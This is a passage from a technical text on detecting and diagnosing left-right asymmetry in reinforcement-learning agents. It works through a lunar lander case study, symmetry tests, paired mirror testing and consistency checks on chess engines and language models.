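An *embedding* also puts many variables on a flat page, but its axes don't stand for any of them. The best-known method, t-SNE, converts the distances between recorded states into probabilities that they are neighbours. It then moves the points on the page until the probabilities calculated from their distances match the original ones as closely as possible. A setting called perplexity is, roughly, a guess at how many close neighbours each point has.

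The resulting picture is good for finding groups of similar states, but people tend to infer more from it than it supports. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran the method on artificial data whose structure they knew in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016). Two clusters came out about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. In a set of three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another, yet at low perplexity all three looked equally far apart. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of pure noise appeared to form clusters.

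These warnings have had little effect. For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers that used embeddings and interviewed researchers in several fields. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method, are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters but not for comparing distances or densities, although people often use them for such comparisons. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) likewise found that papers often ignored the advice not to interpret distances between clusters.

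Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that even clusters that look well separated in a t-SNE plot may be barely separated in the data. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose states in the same cluster are 1 apart and states in different clusters are 3 apart, giving squared distances of 1 and 9. Adding 100 makes these 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.0 and 10.4. The clusters are now barely separated, but t-SNE can draw the same plot. This extreme case requires many dimensions. With the lander's eight variables, at most nine points can all be equally far apart, so the result matters more for agents that see images.

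The lack of meaningful axes is a bigger drawback for a question about left and right. The left of the map doesn't correspond to the left of the landing pad, and a state and its mirror image can end up anywhere. An embedding can still reveal a gross bias if the analyst colours the points by action. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) did this with camera images from a simulated drone that collected cubes by moving left, forward or right. The map for one faulty policy had no patches in the colour for "left", though a count of its actions would have shown the same thing. Mapping was more useful for comparing a good policy, whose actions grouped by what was in the image, with a barely trained one, whose actions were scattered across the map.

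### The lander experiment

Bewley and Lawry took their Soft Actor-Critic agent from RL Baselines Zoo, a public collection of trained agents, where it performed best on this task.

The agent outputs two numbers between −1 and 1 at every step, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. According to Gymnasium, the main engine is off below 0 and runs at 50% to 100% power above 0. The side engines are off between −0.5 and 0.5, so their average command is hard to interpret. An average of −0.4 could come from an agent that never fires a side engine or from one that fires at full power on 40% of steps and outputs 0 on the rest. A map of how often each engine fires would distinguish these two cases.

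The agent earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. It also gains or loses points according to its distance from the pad, its speed and its tilt, and receives 10 for each leg on the ground. It loses 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame in which a side engine fires. An episode counts as solved at 200 points. Hugging Face's *SAC Agent playing LunarLanderContinuous-v2* gives a score of 252 ± 72 for a later Soft Actor-Critic agent. There could still be a large difference between left and right with such a score, since it averages over both.

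Bewley and Lawry grew a tree of up to 1,000 leaves from 100,000 recorded steps of their agent, with equal weights on actions, value and state derivatives. They measured its errors on separate validation records as it grew and chose 450 leaves based on these errors. That is an average of about 220 training records per leaf if all 100,000 steps were used for training. Errors had come close to zero in the road example, but they did not here, and the state derivatives seemed hardest to predict. The maps are therefore a rough summary of the agent, and a weak pattern on them could come from the tree rather than the agent.

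### Maps of position

Five of the projections have x and y on their axes. On the map for the main engine, the agent fires less at high altitude. This is consistent with a lander that falls freely at first and brakes later, though it doesn't concern left and right.

The **density** map shows a dense column above the pad, as well as the dense area where the agent makes its slow corrections. The column comes partly from the simulator, which starts every episode at the top centre with a random push. Density also affects how far to trust the other maps, because they have fewer records to draw on away from the column, where they must distinguish approaches from the left and right.

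The asymmetry appears on the **value** map, where approaches from the left have higher value. Bewley and Lawry don't quantify the difference. The map can't show the cause either, because low value on the right could come from crashes, wasted fuel, missed landings or a longer flight.

The arrows of the **derivative** map follow a less curved route from the left than from the right, so at least part of the difference seems to lie in the path. The map distorts the shape of the flight because one unit of x stands for 10 units of length in the simulator and one unit of y for about 6.7. But this distortion is the same on both sides, so it can't make one route more curved than its mirror image.

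The map for the **side engines** has weaker patterns, the clearest being a dark band at a height of about 1, where the engine tends to fire to the left. An unbiased agent would mirror its firing on the two sides of the pad, so a band that keeps the same colour across the pad would itself be a sign of bias. Bewley and Lawry suggest that the band may explain the wider approaches from the right. This would require the firing to move the lander to the right, either directly or by tilting it so that the main engine pushes it that way. A lander on the left would then move towards the pad, and one on the right would move away from it. The projection can't establish this, but it does identify a height and an engine to investigate.

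### Maps of speed and tilt

With height and vertical speed on the axes, the main engine's firing changes sharply at a height of about 1 and at a vertical speed of zero. The arrows form a U because the lander speeds up as it falls, then slows down before it reaches the ground. These maps explain the weak firing at high altitude, which the map of position could only show as an average over all speeds. They don't distinguish left from right, because both axes are vertical quantities.

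The last set of maps has tilt and spin on its axes. The side engines fire in the directions expected for keeping the lander upright, and value is highest when the spin is close to zero. Most of the arrows circle as they would for a pendulum swinging from side to side through the vertical. In a few leaves the spin jumps instead, probably because a side engine has just switched on or off. The control of tilt looks sensible on both sides of the action map, and Bewley and Lawry found the difference between the two sides only when they traced whole movements.

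### Simulating a trajectory from the tree

An arrow shows the average movement within one region, but not where a complete flight leads. Bewley and Lawry trace complete routes by combining the arrows with the tree's probabilities of moving from one leaf to another.

The first stage finds the most probable sequence of leaves between a chosen start and a chosen end. Each move has a weight of 1 divided by its probability, and the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its moves, so the most probable sequence has the lowest weight. For example, a route with two moves of probability 0.5 and 0.5 has a weight of 4, while a route with three moves of probability 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 has a weight of about 3.1. The second route is more probable despite its extra move. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the lowest-weight path through a network, finds the best sequence without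 trying them all. If it finds none, no chain of recorded moves connects the two leaves.

The second stage turns the sequence into a line. The program places a point on each border that the route crosses and joins the points with straight segments. It then slides the points along their borders to reduce

Σ (angle between the segment through a leaf and that leaf's arrow)²

The angles depend on the units, so the program first divides each variable by the standard deviation of its changes.

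For example, suppose a leaf is a square with sides from 0 to 1. The route enters on the left side at a height of 0.8, and the leaf's arrow points right and down at 45 degrees. If the exit point starts at the same height on the right side, the segment is horizontal and 45 degrees off the arrow's direction. Moving the exit point down to the bottom right corner reduces the error to about 6 degrees. The point can't move any lower because it must stay on the border with the next leaf, and aligning the route with that leaf's arrow may move the point back up.

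On the road, the simulated routes followed the arrows well. But the method is slow and can settle on a poor line when a better one exists. Some routes may also be impossible to follow, because the tree's probabilities don't separate fast and slow visits to a leaf.

### What the trajectories showed

For the lander, Bewley and Lawry drew all the possible routes between a start zone and an end zone, with the more probable ones darker. The first plot shows approaches to the pad from both sides. Those from the right are wider and occasionally miss the pad, after which the lander has to shuffle along the ground into position. They identify this as a major source of lost value. It may also explain some of the slow corrections on the density map, though that map doesn't show which side those landers came from.

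A second plot confirms the U-shaped pattern of vertical speed, which is close to a quadratic curve. The third shows how the lander straightens up after tilting. It returns directly to upright from a left tilt, but from a right tilt it tends to go past upright and has to come back. Engineers would take this overshoot as a sign of a badly tuned controller.

The paper gives the condition for a left tilt as φ < 0.5, where φ is the angle. This must be a misprint, because an upright lander, with an angle of 0, would also meet it. The words "to the left" are more reliable than the inequality, and anyone repeating the test should check which sign the simulator gives to a left tilt. The comparison is also fair only if the two groups of routes start with opposite spins, because a lander already spinning quickly towards upright is more likely to overshoot, whichever side it starts from.

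### Is the agent asymmetric?

Bewley and Lawry conclude that the policy is "chronically asymmetric" despite its high reward. Their evidence makes it likely that this agent behaved differently on the two sides in the flights they recorded. But "chronically" implies a lasting trait that would show up again in new flights, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Bewley and Lawry give no error bars, and they don't report how many landings came from each side or how much the returns varied. If the returns have a standard deviation of 72, a rough figure based on the later agent's score, and there are 100 landings from each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 10 points, so a difference of up to 20 points could easily be chance. A few landings that missed the pad could also lower the value on the right, bend the arrows there and produce the wide simulated routes.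 All three results come from the same flights and the same tree, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

The tilt result is more independent, because it concerns different variables and a different part of the control problem. An agent that straightens up badly from one side might well steer badly from one side too. The tilt result is the best reason to think the asymmetry is more than a few unlucky landings, although it comes from the same log. There was also some choice in what to show, since the published projections use three of the 28 possible pairs of the eight variables. Someone who looks through many maps will probably find an odd-looking one even if the agent treats both sides equally.

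The averages could also mislead, and more flights wouldn't fix this. Every episode starts in the centre with a random push, so a tile to the left of the pad mixes landers that are still drifting outwards with others that are already on their way back. The two groups differ in speed and tilt, and probably in value. If landers on the right spend longer drifting outwards, the map will show lower value there even if the agent handles each individual state equally well on both sides. The agent's behaviour would still be asymmetric, but the asymmetry would have arisen earlier in the flight than it appears on the map. A projection limited to landers moving towards the pad, with similar speeds and mirrored tilts on each side, would help to show where it arose.

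The maps also don't establish that the agent is responsible for the overshoot. Bewley and Lawry assume the environment is symmetric, but Gymnasium lists a simulator bug that makes the side thrusters shift position on the lander's body as it tilts, which changes their turning force. If that change differs between left and right tilts, the simulator could contribute to the overshoot. Flying the agent from pairs of mirrored starts would show whether the difference is repeatable, and checking the simulator would show whether the agent is the cause.

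## Testing whether an asymmetry belongs to the agent

An analyst has to check that the simulator works the same way on both sides before attributing the left-right difference on Bewley and Lawry's maps to the agent. This check requires an exact definition of symmetry.

### What makes an environment symmetric

Let Ms be the mirror image of a state s, and Ma the mirror image of an action a. Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, set three conditions for a symmetric environment:

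P(Ms′ | Ms, Ma) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(Ms, Ma) = R(s, a)

P₀(Ms) = P₀(s)

The top line means that mirrored actions in mirrored states lead to mirrored results with the same probability. The middle line means that mirrored actions in mirrored states earn the same reward, and the bottom line means that episodes are equally likely to start in a state and in its mirror image. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves out the condition on starting states. This is reasonable for questions about value, because a state's value doesn't depend on how often episodes start there, but the condition matters for density maps, which depend on where episodes start.

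For the lander, the mirror transformation is

M(x, y, vx, vy, φ, ω, left leg, right leg) = (−x, y, −vx, vy, −φ, −ω, right leg, left leg)

M(main engine, side engine) = (main engine, −side engine)

where vx and vy are the horizontal and vertical speeds, φ is the tilt and ω is the spin. For example, a lander that is left of the pad, drifting right and touching the ground with its right leg becomes one that is right of the pad, drifting left and touching the ground with its left leg.

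The simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, also shows which sign means a left tilt. Its demonstration controller sets a positive target angle when the lander is to the right of the pad. The lander has to lean left to get back, so a positive angle is a left tilt. Bewley and Lawry's condition for a left tilt, φ < 0.5, was therefore probably meant to be φ > 0.5.

### Checking the lander's simulator

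An analyst can check a simulator by replaying mirrored versions of recorded steps. If action a led from s to s′, the analyst puts the simulator into Ms, applies Ma, and checks that the result is Ms′ with the same reward. If the simulator adds random noise, the analyst has to mirror the noise too or compare averages over many repeats. Without a simulator, the analyst can run a weaker test on a log. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses recorded steps to estimate how probable each transition is, and judges a proposed symmetry by how well the transformed steps fit that estimate.

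The lander's code is public. The file described here is a later release of the version that Bewley and Lawry used. It puts the landing pad in the centre, and the craft's outline and legs are symmetric about its middle. The opening push is as likely to go left as right. The rewards use only quantities that mirroring leaves unchanged, such as the distance from the pad and the size of the tilt. The code ends an episode at either the left or the right edge, although the file's description gives only the right-edge condition, x greater than 1.

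That leaves the bug listed by Gymnasium, which makes the side thrusters shift on the lander's body as it tilts. Apart from a part that depends on the firing direction, which also mirrors, the code applies the thrust at this distance from the lander's centre:

(−17 sin φ, 14 cos φ)

The bug is the mismatch between 17 and 14, since the point would stay fixed on the body if both numbers were the same. At a tilt of 0.3 radians the formula gives (−5.0, 13.4), and at −0.3 it gives the mirror image, (5.0, 13.4). The bug therefore makes the lander equally awkward to steer in both directions, so it can't explain why the agent overshoots from one side only.

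Outside the pad, the simulator draws new random ground heights for every episode, and the eight numbers in the state don't include them. There may be a hill under a lander on the left and a valley at the matching place on the right. A single landscape is therefore not symmetric, but the code draws heights in the same way on both sides, so the differences even out over many episodes. The optional wind, which is off by default, is also missing from the state, and an exact mirror image would have to reverse it. The physics engine may also leave tiny numerical differences when both legs touch the ground. With those reservations, Bewley and Lawry were right to call the environment symmetric.

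### Why a gap in value means a loss

In a symmetric environment, the best achievable value is the same in a state and in its mirror image. Suppose the best policy averages a return of 90 from some state on the left. A mirrored copy of that policy, started from the mirrored state on the right, would fly the mirror image of every run with the same probabilities and the same rewards, so it would also average 90. No policy can do better than 90 on the right, because its own mirrored copy would then beat 90 on the left. If V* is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve, then

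V*(Ms) = V*(s)

*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives the general form of this result, which covers rotations and other symmetries, under the name "optimal value equivalence".

A trained agent's own values, written Vπ, need not be equal. Suppose they are 60 on the left and 48 on the right. The agent's 60 shows that a return of at least 60 is possible on the left, so it must be possible on the right too, and the agent is losing at least 12 points there. In general,

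loss at Ms = V*(Ms) − Vπ(Ms) = V*(s) − Vπ(Ms) ≥ Vπ(s) − Vπ(Ms)

The last step holds because no policy has a higher value than V*. The gap is only a lower bound on the loss. If the best possible value is 90, the agent loses 42 points on the right and 30 on the left. An agent that crashes every time on both sides has no gap, even though it loses value on both.

A known policy recovers the 12 points. Whenever an episode starts on the right, a program can mirror every state before giving it to the agent and mirror every action the agent returns. The agent then behaves as if it had started on the left.

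The argument holds only if the 60 and the 48 are true values. If the analyst takes them from the agent's critic, the gap proves only that the critic is wrong somewhere or that the agent does worse on one side.

### Preferences that cost nothing

An agent can have lopsided actions or a lopsided density map without losing any return. Suppose a car is heading straight for a tree in the middle of a wide road. Passing the tree on either side gives a return of 100, and hitting it gives −100. If the agent always passes on the left, its action map has a single colour and its density map is empty to the right of the tree, but it gets the maximum return of 100 every time. The clockwise foragers described earlier may have a similarly harmless preference.

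If the car is slightly to the right of the tree's centre, passing on the left takes a longer detour, and the agent might earn 99. From the mirrored state, slightly to the left, it earns 100. The agent therefore earns only 1 less in the first state because of its habit of passing on the left.

The tree example also shows why an optimal policy need not be equivariant. When the tree is dead ahead, the state is its own mirror image, so an equivariant policy has to treat left and right alike. If the policy is deterministic, it has to drive straight into the tree. It can avoid the tree only by choosing left or right at random with equal probability. In general, only some optimal policies are equivariant, although *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* states that the optimal policy is. Su and colleagues mention the problem with such neutral states and avoid it in their walking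 robots by adding the phase of the stride to the state.

A lopsided density map is still a useful clue. In an environment that meets all three conditions, an equivariant policy produces a symmetric map, apart from chance variation, so a clearly lopsided map means the policy is not equivariant. The analyst can then test whether this affects the policy's returns.

### The paired mirror test

The test of value compares the agent's returns from matching states:

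1. Choose one state at random from each of 200 recorded episodes.
2. Construct the mirror image of each state.
3. Run the agent to the end of the episode from both states.
4. In each pair, subtract the return of the run that started on the right from the return of the run that started on the left.

This is an example of what software testers call metamorphic testing. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing learned policies, recommends it when nobody can specify the correct result. Nobody knows the best possible return from a given point in a lander's flight, but it must be the same from the mirrored point.

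Suppose the 200 differences have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 40/√200, or about 2.8, and the 95% interval is

12 ± 1.96 × 2.8, or about 6.5 to 17.5

The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By the argument above, the agent loses at least 12 points on average when it starts from the right-hand states, or at least 6.5 if we use the end of the interval closest to zero.

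Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because a difficult height or speed affects both runs, so much of the variation cancels in the subtraction. If the returns have a standard deviation of 72, the rough figure used earlier for the lander, 200 unmatched flights from each side would give the same difference a standard error of 7.2. The interval would run from about −2 to 26, which includes zero.

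Taking only one state per episode keeps the pairs independent. Taking five states from each of 40 episodes would also give 200 pairs, but states from the same flight tend to give similar differences. In the extreme case where all five give the same difference, the 200 pairs amount to only 40 independent pairs, and the interval widens to about −0.4 to 24.4. Repeating the runs from each state reduces the noise within a pair but doesn't add pairs.

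The lander's eight state numbers aren't enough to restart a flight, because they leave out the angles and speeds of the legs, which are separate bodies, and the score saved from the previous step, which is needed to calculate the reward. The software library plangym adds commands for saving and restoring the simulation. It also offers flat ground and engines without noise, although an agent may behave differently there than on the rough ground it trained on. Its setting for continuous engines seems to have no effect, because the underlying code switches it off. The library would need a small repair before it could run Bewley and Lawry's agent.

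Mirroring the agent is easier than mirroring the simulator. The analyst saves one moment of a flight and continues from it twice, once with the agent acting normally and once with a program that mirrors every state the agent receives and every action it returns. In a symmetric environment, the mirrored agent's expected return equals the normal agent's expected return from the mirrored state, so the analyst doesn't have to flip the terrain or the legs. If both runs use the same random numbers and the agent makes no random choices, an equivariant agent would fly exactly the same path twice, so any difference between the paths must come from the policy.

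### Why pairs avoid the confounding in a projected map

In the earlier invented example, the left looked 18 points better on a projected map only because more of its descents were slow. The paired test compares each descent with one of the same speed, so every difference in that example is zero.

The analyst can pair the starts of episodes, matching each opening push to the left with an equal push to the right, so that the test includes the effect of whatever made the agent descend faster on the right. Repeating the test with later states helps locate the problem. If the gap is 12 points at the start but zero for states halfway down, the agent handles the second half equally well from matching states, so the loss comes from what it does earlier.

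Pairing the starts also avoids a problem with unfamiliar states. If an agent nearly always approaches from the left, it rarely meets the mirror images of its recorded states. A flight that starts from one of these mirror images may go badly, but this has little effect on the agent's ordinary score. Mirrored starts are equally likely in the lander's simulator, so a performance gap between them does affect that score.

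Bewley and Lawry didn't run a paired test. Judging from the code, the simulator is unlikely to have caused their result, but new flights would still be needed to show that the difference is repeatable.

### The symmetry index

The *symmetry index* expresses a difference between left and right as a percentage of their average:

symmetry index = 2 × |right − left| / (right + left) × 100%

An agent that lands safely in 60% of flights from the left and 48% from the right has an index of 2 × 12/108, or 22%. For scores that can't be negative, the index runs from 0% when the scores are equal to 200% when one score is zero.

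Su and colleagues used the index for a robot that pushes open doors, some hinged on the left and some on the right. After ordinary training on both kinds of door, the index was 12.25 and the average success rate was 61%, which corresponds to roughly 65% on one kind and 57% on the other. After training on only one kind, the index was 199.96, so the robot almost never opened the other kind. The index measures only the balance between the two kinds, so a low value does not imply a high success rate. A network built to be equivariant had an index of only 1.65 after training on both kinds, but its average success rate was 60%, no better than the ordinary network's.

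Because the index ignores the sign of the difference, chance can only push a balanced agent's index up from zero. If an agent's true success rate is 60% on both sides, tests of 100 runs per side will give an average index of about 9. With 10,000 runs per side, the average falls to about 1. An index of 9 is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

The index is also unsuitable for scores that can be negative, such as the lander's returns. Returns of 60 and −40 give an index of 1,000, and returns of 50 and −50 require dividing by zero. Adding a constant to every return changes the index, although the agent's behaviour and the gap stay the same. For returns, the paired difference and its interval are more informative.

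### A chess engine on rotated boards

Chess provides large-scale evidence that a very strong system can treat equivalent situations differently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).

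Only pawns and castling make the orientation of a chessboard matter, so rotating or reflecting a position without either doesn't change its true value. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluation. The difference was greater than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and greater than 0.5 in 0.09%. They also swapped the two players' pieces in 400,000 positions from master-level games, and the evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of cases.

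The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The rotated boards were artificial positions with eight pieces, and each had seven chances to produce a large difference, while each colour-swapped board had only one. Leela's design probably matters too. Like AlphaZero, the system it follows, Leela gives its network the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the colours changes little in the input. The neural-network version of Stockfish, an engine with a different design, showed the opposite pattern, with differences above 0.1 in 5.6% of rotated positions and 15.3% of colour-swapped ones.

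More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues tested whether Leela's evaluation stays about the same after it plays its own recommended move. When they increased the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 positions per evaluation, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the failure threshold. In a separate experiment with 1,600 positions per evaluation, Leela's evaluations of original and rotated boards still differed by more than 0.1 in 3.8% of cases.

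Random testing can also miss the worst failures. The researchers searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest differences. It found about as many differences above 0.1 as random sampling did, but 4 to 10 times as many above 0.5. Similarly, the average gap for a lander could be small even if a few pairs of states had very different outcomes.

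These gaps are errors in evaluation, unlike the lander's gap in returns. If Leela's evaluations of two equivalent positions differ by 0.1, at least one must be wrong by 0.05 or more, because both positions have the same true value. But Leela might still choose the best move in both. Measuring any loss in playing strength would require playing games out from both positions.

### Language models on reflected boards

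Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran similar tests on six language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model a position in the standard one-line text notation and asked for an evaluation in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) from White's viewpoint. They used 500 pairs of positions for each kind of reflection or rotation, and counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations differed by no more than 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

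All six models failed when the researchers rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. The share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Many answers declared the position illegal instead of evaluating it, often because one side supposedly had two kings, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. In total, the models gave no evaluation for 1,367 rotated positions, but for only 355 of the originals. They seem to have misread the text before they began to judge the position. In most of the rotated positions, the white king stood on one of the two rows at Black's end of the board, where it rarely appears in normal games.

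Left-right reflection was easier, and the most consistent model, DeepSeek Chat, was consistent on 76.0% of pairs. Kimi K2 Turbo had the smallest average gap, at 95 centipawns, but that average excludes 109 pairs for which it didn't give both evaluations. When those pairs are counted as failures, it was consistent on 71.0%. The same precaution applies to an agent's paired runs, because dropping those that crash or time out can make the agent look more balanced than it is.

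Reflecting a position puts the king on the wrong square for castling, so the reflection removed castling rights from 349 of the 500 pairs. The rotation removed them from 223. These pairs are not exact mirror images, so even a perfect evaluator might score their two positions differently. To limit this problem, Hu and colleagues kept a pair only if Stockfish's evaluations of the two positions differed by no more than 80 centipawns and its estimates of the chance of winning differed by no more than 0.05. A difference of more than 300 is therefore unlikely to come from castling alone, although Stockfish's evaluations can also be wrong at the shallow search depth they used.

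Swapping the colours is a cleaner test, because it preserves castling rights and should change only the sign of the evaluation. All six models had a larger average gap in this test than in the left-right reflection test. The two tests used different positions, but the result suggests the models would have been inconsistent even without the castling problem.

The researchers asked for each evaluation only once, so some of the gaps may come from variation between a model's repeated evaluations of the same board. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that work through a position before judging it.

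## Finding and removing the cause of an asymmetry

A left-right difference can come from the map, the agent's code, the environment or the agent's training. Checking them in that order saves time, because redrawing a map takes minutes and retraining an agent can take days.

### Plotting and sampling errors

Plotting code can treat the two sides of a map differently. For instance, a parked car has a speed of exactly 0, so a grid with a border at 0 puts all parked cars on one side. To test the code, the analyst replaces every record with its mirror image and draws the map again. The new map should be the exact mirror image of the old one. A decision tree may fail this test even if the code is correct, because when two cuts score equally well, the program has to pick one, and that choice can affect every later cut.

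Mirroring can also show whether the difference is just luck. For each recorded episode, the analyst tosses a coin and, on heads, mirrors the whole episode. They measure the gap between left and right in the resulting log, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the agent, the environment and the starting states are all symmetric between left and right, an episode and its mirror image are equally likely, so the real log should look like one of the randomly mirrored logs. If only 20 of those 1,000 logs have a gap at least as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. This test needs no simulator, so Bewley and Lawry could have run it on their recording of the lander.

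### Ties and rounding in the code

When two actions have equal scores, many programs take whichever comes first in the list. If "left" comes before "right", an agent with no reason to prefer either will always go left. Exact ties are rare in a trained neural network but common in a table of values that all start at zero. Rounding can have a similar effect, because a program that always rounds halves up turns 0.5 into 1 but −0.5 into 0.

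To test whether tie-breaking causes the asymmetry, the analyst can reverse the order of the actions or make the program break ties at random. If the preference then changes sides or disappears, the tie-breaking code was the cause.

### Uneven starting states and physics

Replaying mirrored steps, as described earlier, tests the physics and rewards for asymmetry. To check the starting states, the analyst counts how many episodes begin on each side. The count should cover all of training, because an agent can keep a habit it learned from starting states it no longer encounters.

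*Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged robot trained to climb onto a box. The robot's front and back are nearly alike, so it can climb forwards or backwards equally well. Early in training it always started facing the box, and later it started at random angles. With the ordinary training method, it kept turning to face the box before climbing, then turned again on top to reach the required orientation. A log of the finished agent would show evenly spread starting angles, so the cause could not be found from it.

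When the researchers tried random angles from the beginning, the robot learned to climb sideways, which didn't work for taller boxes.

### Comparing seeds

If these checks find nothing, the next step is to train several agents with different seeds and run the paired mirror test on each. If some do better from the left and others from the right, chance in training probably decided the side. If they all do better from the same side, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the environment or the code.

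A few runs can agree by luck. If each side is equally likely, then

probability that n runs all favour the same side = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If each run is equally likely to favour either side, all of them will favour the same side 25% of the time with three runs and about 3% of the time with six. The runs don't have to be unanimous, since nine or more out of ten will favour the same side by chance only about 2% of the time. Only agents with a clear gap should count, because the sign of a tiny gap means little. The runs must also be independent. Agents that continue from the same half-trained checkpoint will share any bias it already had.

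To find the cause of a constant bias, the analyst can train new agents through the mirroring program from the paired test, which swaps left and right between the simulator and the agent. If the environment causes the bias, the new agents will do better from the same side of the simulator as before. If the agent's code causes it, they will do better from the opposite side.

Bewley and Lawry studied only one lander agent, so they could not compare agents trained with different seeds. The simulator's code shows no imbalance in the starting states or the physics, so chance in training is the most likely cause. Six new agents would be enough for a first test.

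### Robots that favour one foot

Su and colleagues saw the favoured side change from run to run. They trained simulated four-legged robots on four tasks: pushing open doors, dribbling a ball, turning while standing on two legs, and walking up a slope on two legs. They used three seeds for each training method and tested the results in 2,000 copies of the simulation, with 10 episodes in each.

In the turning task, robots trained with the ordinary method (PPO) kept their balance by standing with one foot ahead of the other. The right foot was in front in two runs and behind in one. This stance made the body shake, and the robots turned differently to the left and to the right.

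Since one run had the opposite stance, nothing forced the right foot forward every time. But three runs are too few to rule out a weaker influence. If a flaw in the simulator put the right foot forward in 80% of runs, there would still be a 38% chance of getting two runs with the right foot forward and one with it back.

Training can amplify a small, accidental asymmetry. A neural network starts with random weights, so its first actions differ slightly between a state and its mirror image. If the agent happens to succeed on the left first, it may go left more often and get more practice there. Mittal and colleagues say that an asymmetry tends to grow once it has appeared, though they don't test this directly.

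Asymmetry appeared even in a very simple task, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. When the pole started flat on the right, the cart swung it up at once. When the pole started flat on the left, the cart first let it fall through to the other side. The average returns from equivalent starts differed by up to 0.353, which is large compared with an average return of about −2.5.

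### Finding when the bias arose

The most direct way to find out when a bias appeared during training is to run the paired mirror test on a series of checkpoints. The figures here are invented.

| Training episodes | Return from the left | Return from the right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −180 | −182 | 2 |
| 100 | −90 | −88 | −2 |
| 200 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| 300 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 400 | 210 | 195 | 15 |

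The gap appears between episodes 100 and 200, so the analyst can restart training from the checkpoint at episode 100 with several new seeds. If the favoured side varies, the direction of the gap depended on chance after episode 100. If the same side is always favoured, the cause was either already present in the checkpoint or is common to all the restarts. Restarting from the untrained network would help distinguish these two possibilities.

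An analyst who doesn't know what to look for can return to the contrastive method of Bewley and colleagues. To decide where to divide the states and the training time, it measures how much the agent's moves between regions differ from one period to another, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H(Σ ρᵢJᵢ) − Σ ρᵢH(Jᵢ)

Jᵢ is the share of each kind of move in period i, and ρᵢ is the period's weight, usually its share of the records. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. The divergence is zero if the shares of each kind of move are the same in every period.

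For example, suppose half of an agent's moves out of the centre go left in an early period and 10% do in a later one. If the two periods are weighted equally, 30% of the combined moves go left. Using logarithms to base 2, the entropy of the combined moves is 0.88, and the entropies of the two periods are 1 and 0.47, which average 0.73. The divergence is the difference between 0.88 and 0.73, about 0.15, where 1 would mean that the two periods had no moves in common.

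Bewley and colleagues applied the method to a lander. As a check, they had it fly at random for 250 episodes before learning for another 250. The method divided the 500 episodes into six periods and correctly placed all the borders between them in the learning phase. Of the 11 cuts between regions, eight were on horizontal position or speed, and the first was close to the centre line.

Early in training, the lander tipped over too far as it flew left. It then drifted left more slowly, briefly stopped approaching from the left, and finally resumed doing so along a curved path that ended on the pad. A checkpoint from the period without left-hand approaches would have shown a strong bias that later training removed.

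The method detects change rather than asymmetry, so if an agent favours the left equally throughout training, this bias will not produce a border between periods. The borders are also approximate, because each period of the lander's training had to last at least 15 episodes.

### Following attention through training

A bias may also appear in the information an agent uses. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured how much different objects on the screen contributed to an agent's output as it learned. Their main technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among each layer's inputs while keeping the total constant. They added up the contributions of each object's pixels and averaged the totals over the same 50 screens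 throughout training, so any change had to come from the network.

In *Breakout*, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each of four algorithms trained ten agents to play it. Early in training, before their scores improved much, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks. Those trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, ended with about 20%, although QR-DQN scored about the same as A2C and PPO.

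Beylier and colleagues tested whether this mattered by changing the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, but the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall had no measurable effect on any agent.

In all four games tested, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar attention than agents trained with different algorithms. An asymmetry that stays on the same side across seeds could therefore come from the algorithm, so the analyst should try a second algorithm before attributing it to the environment.

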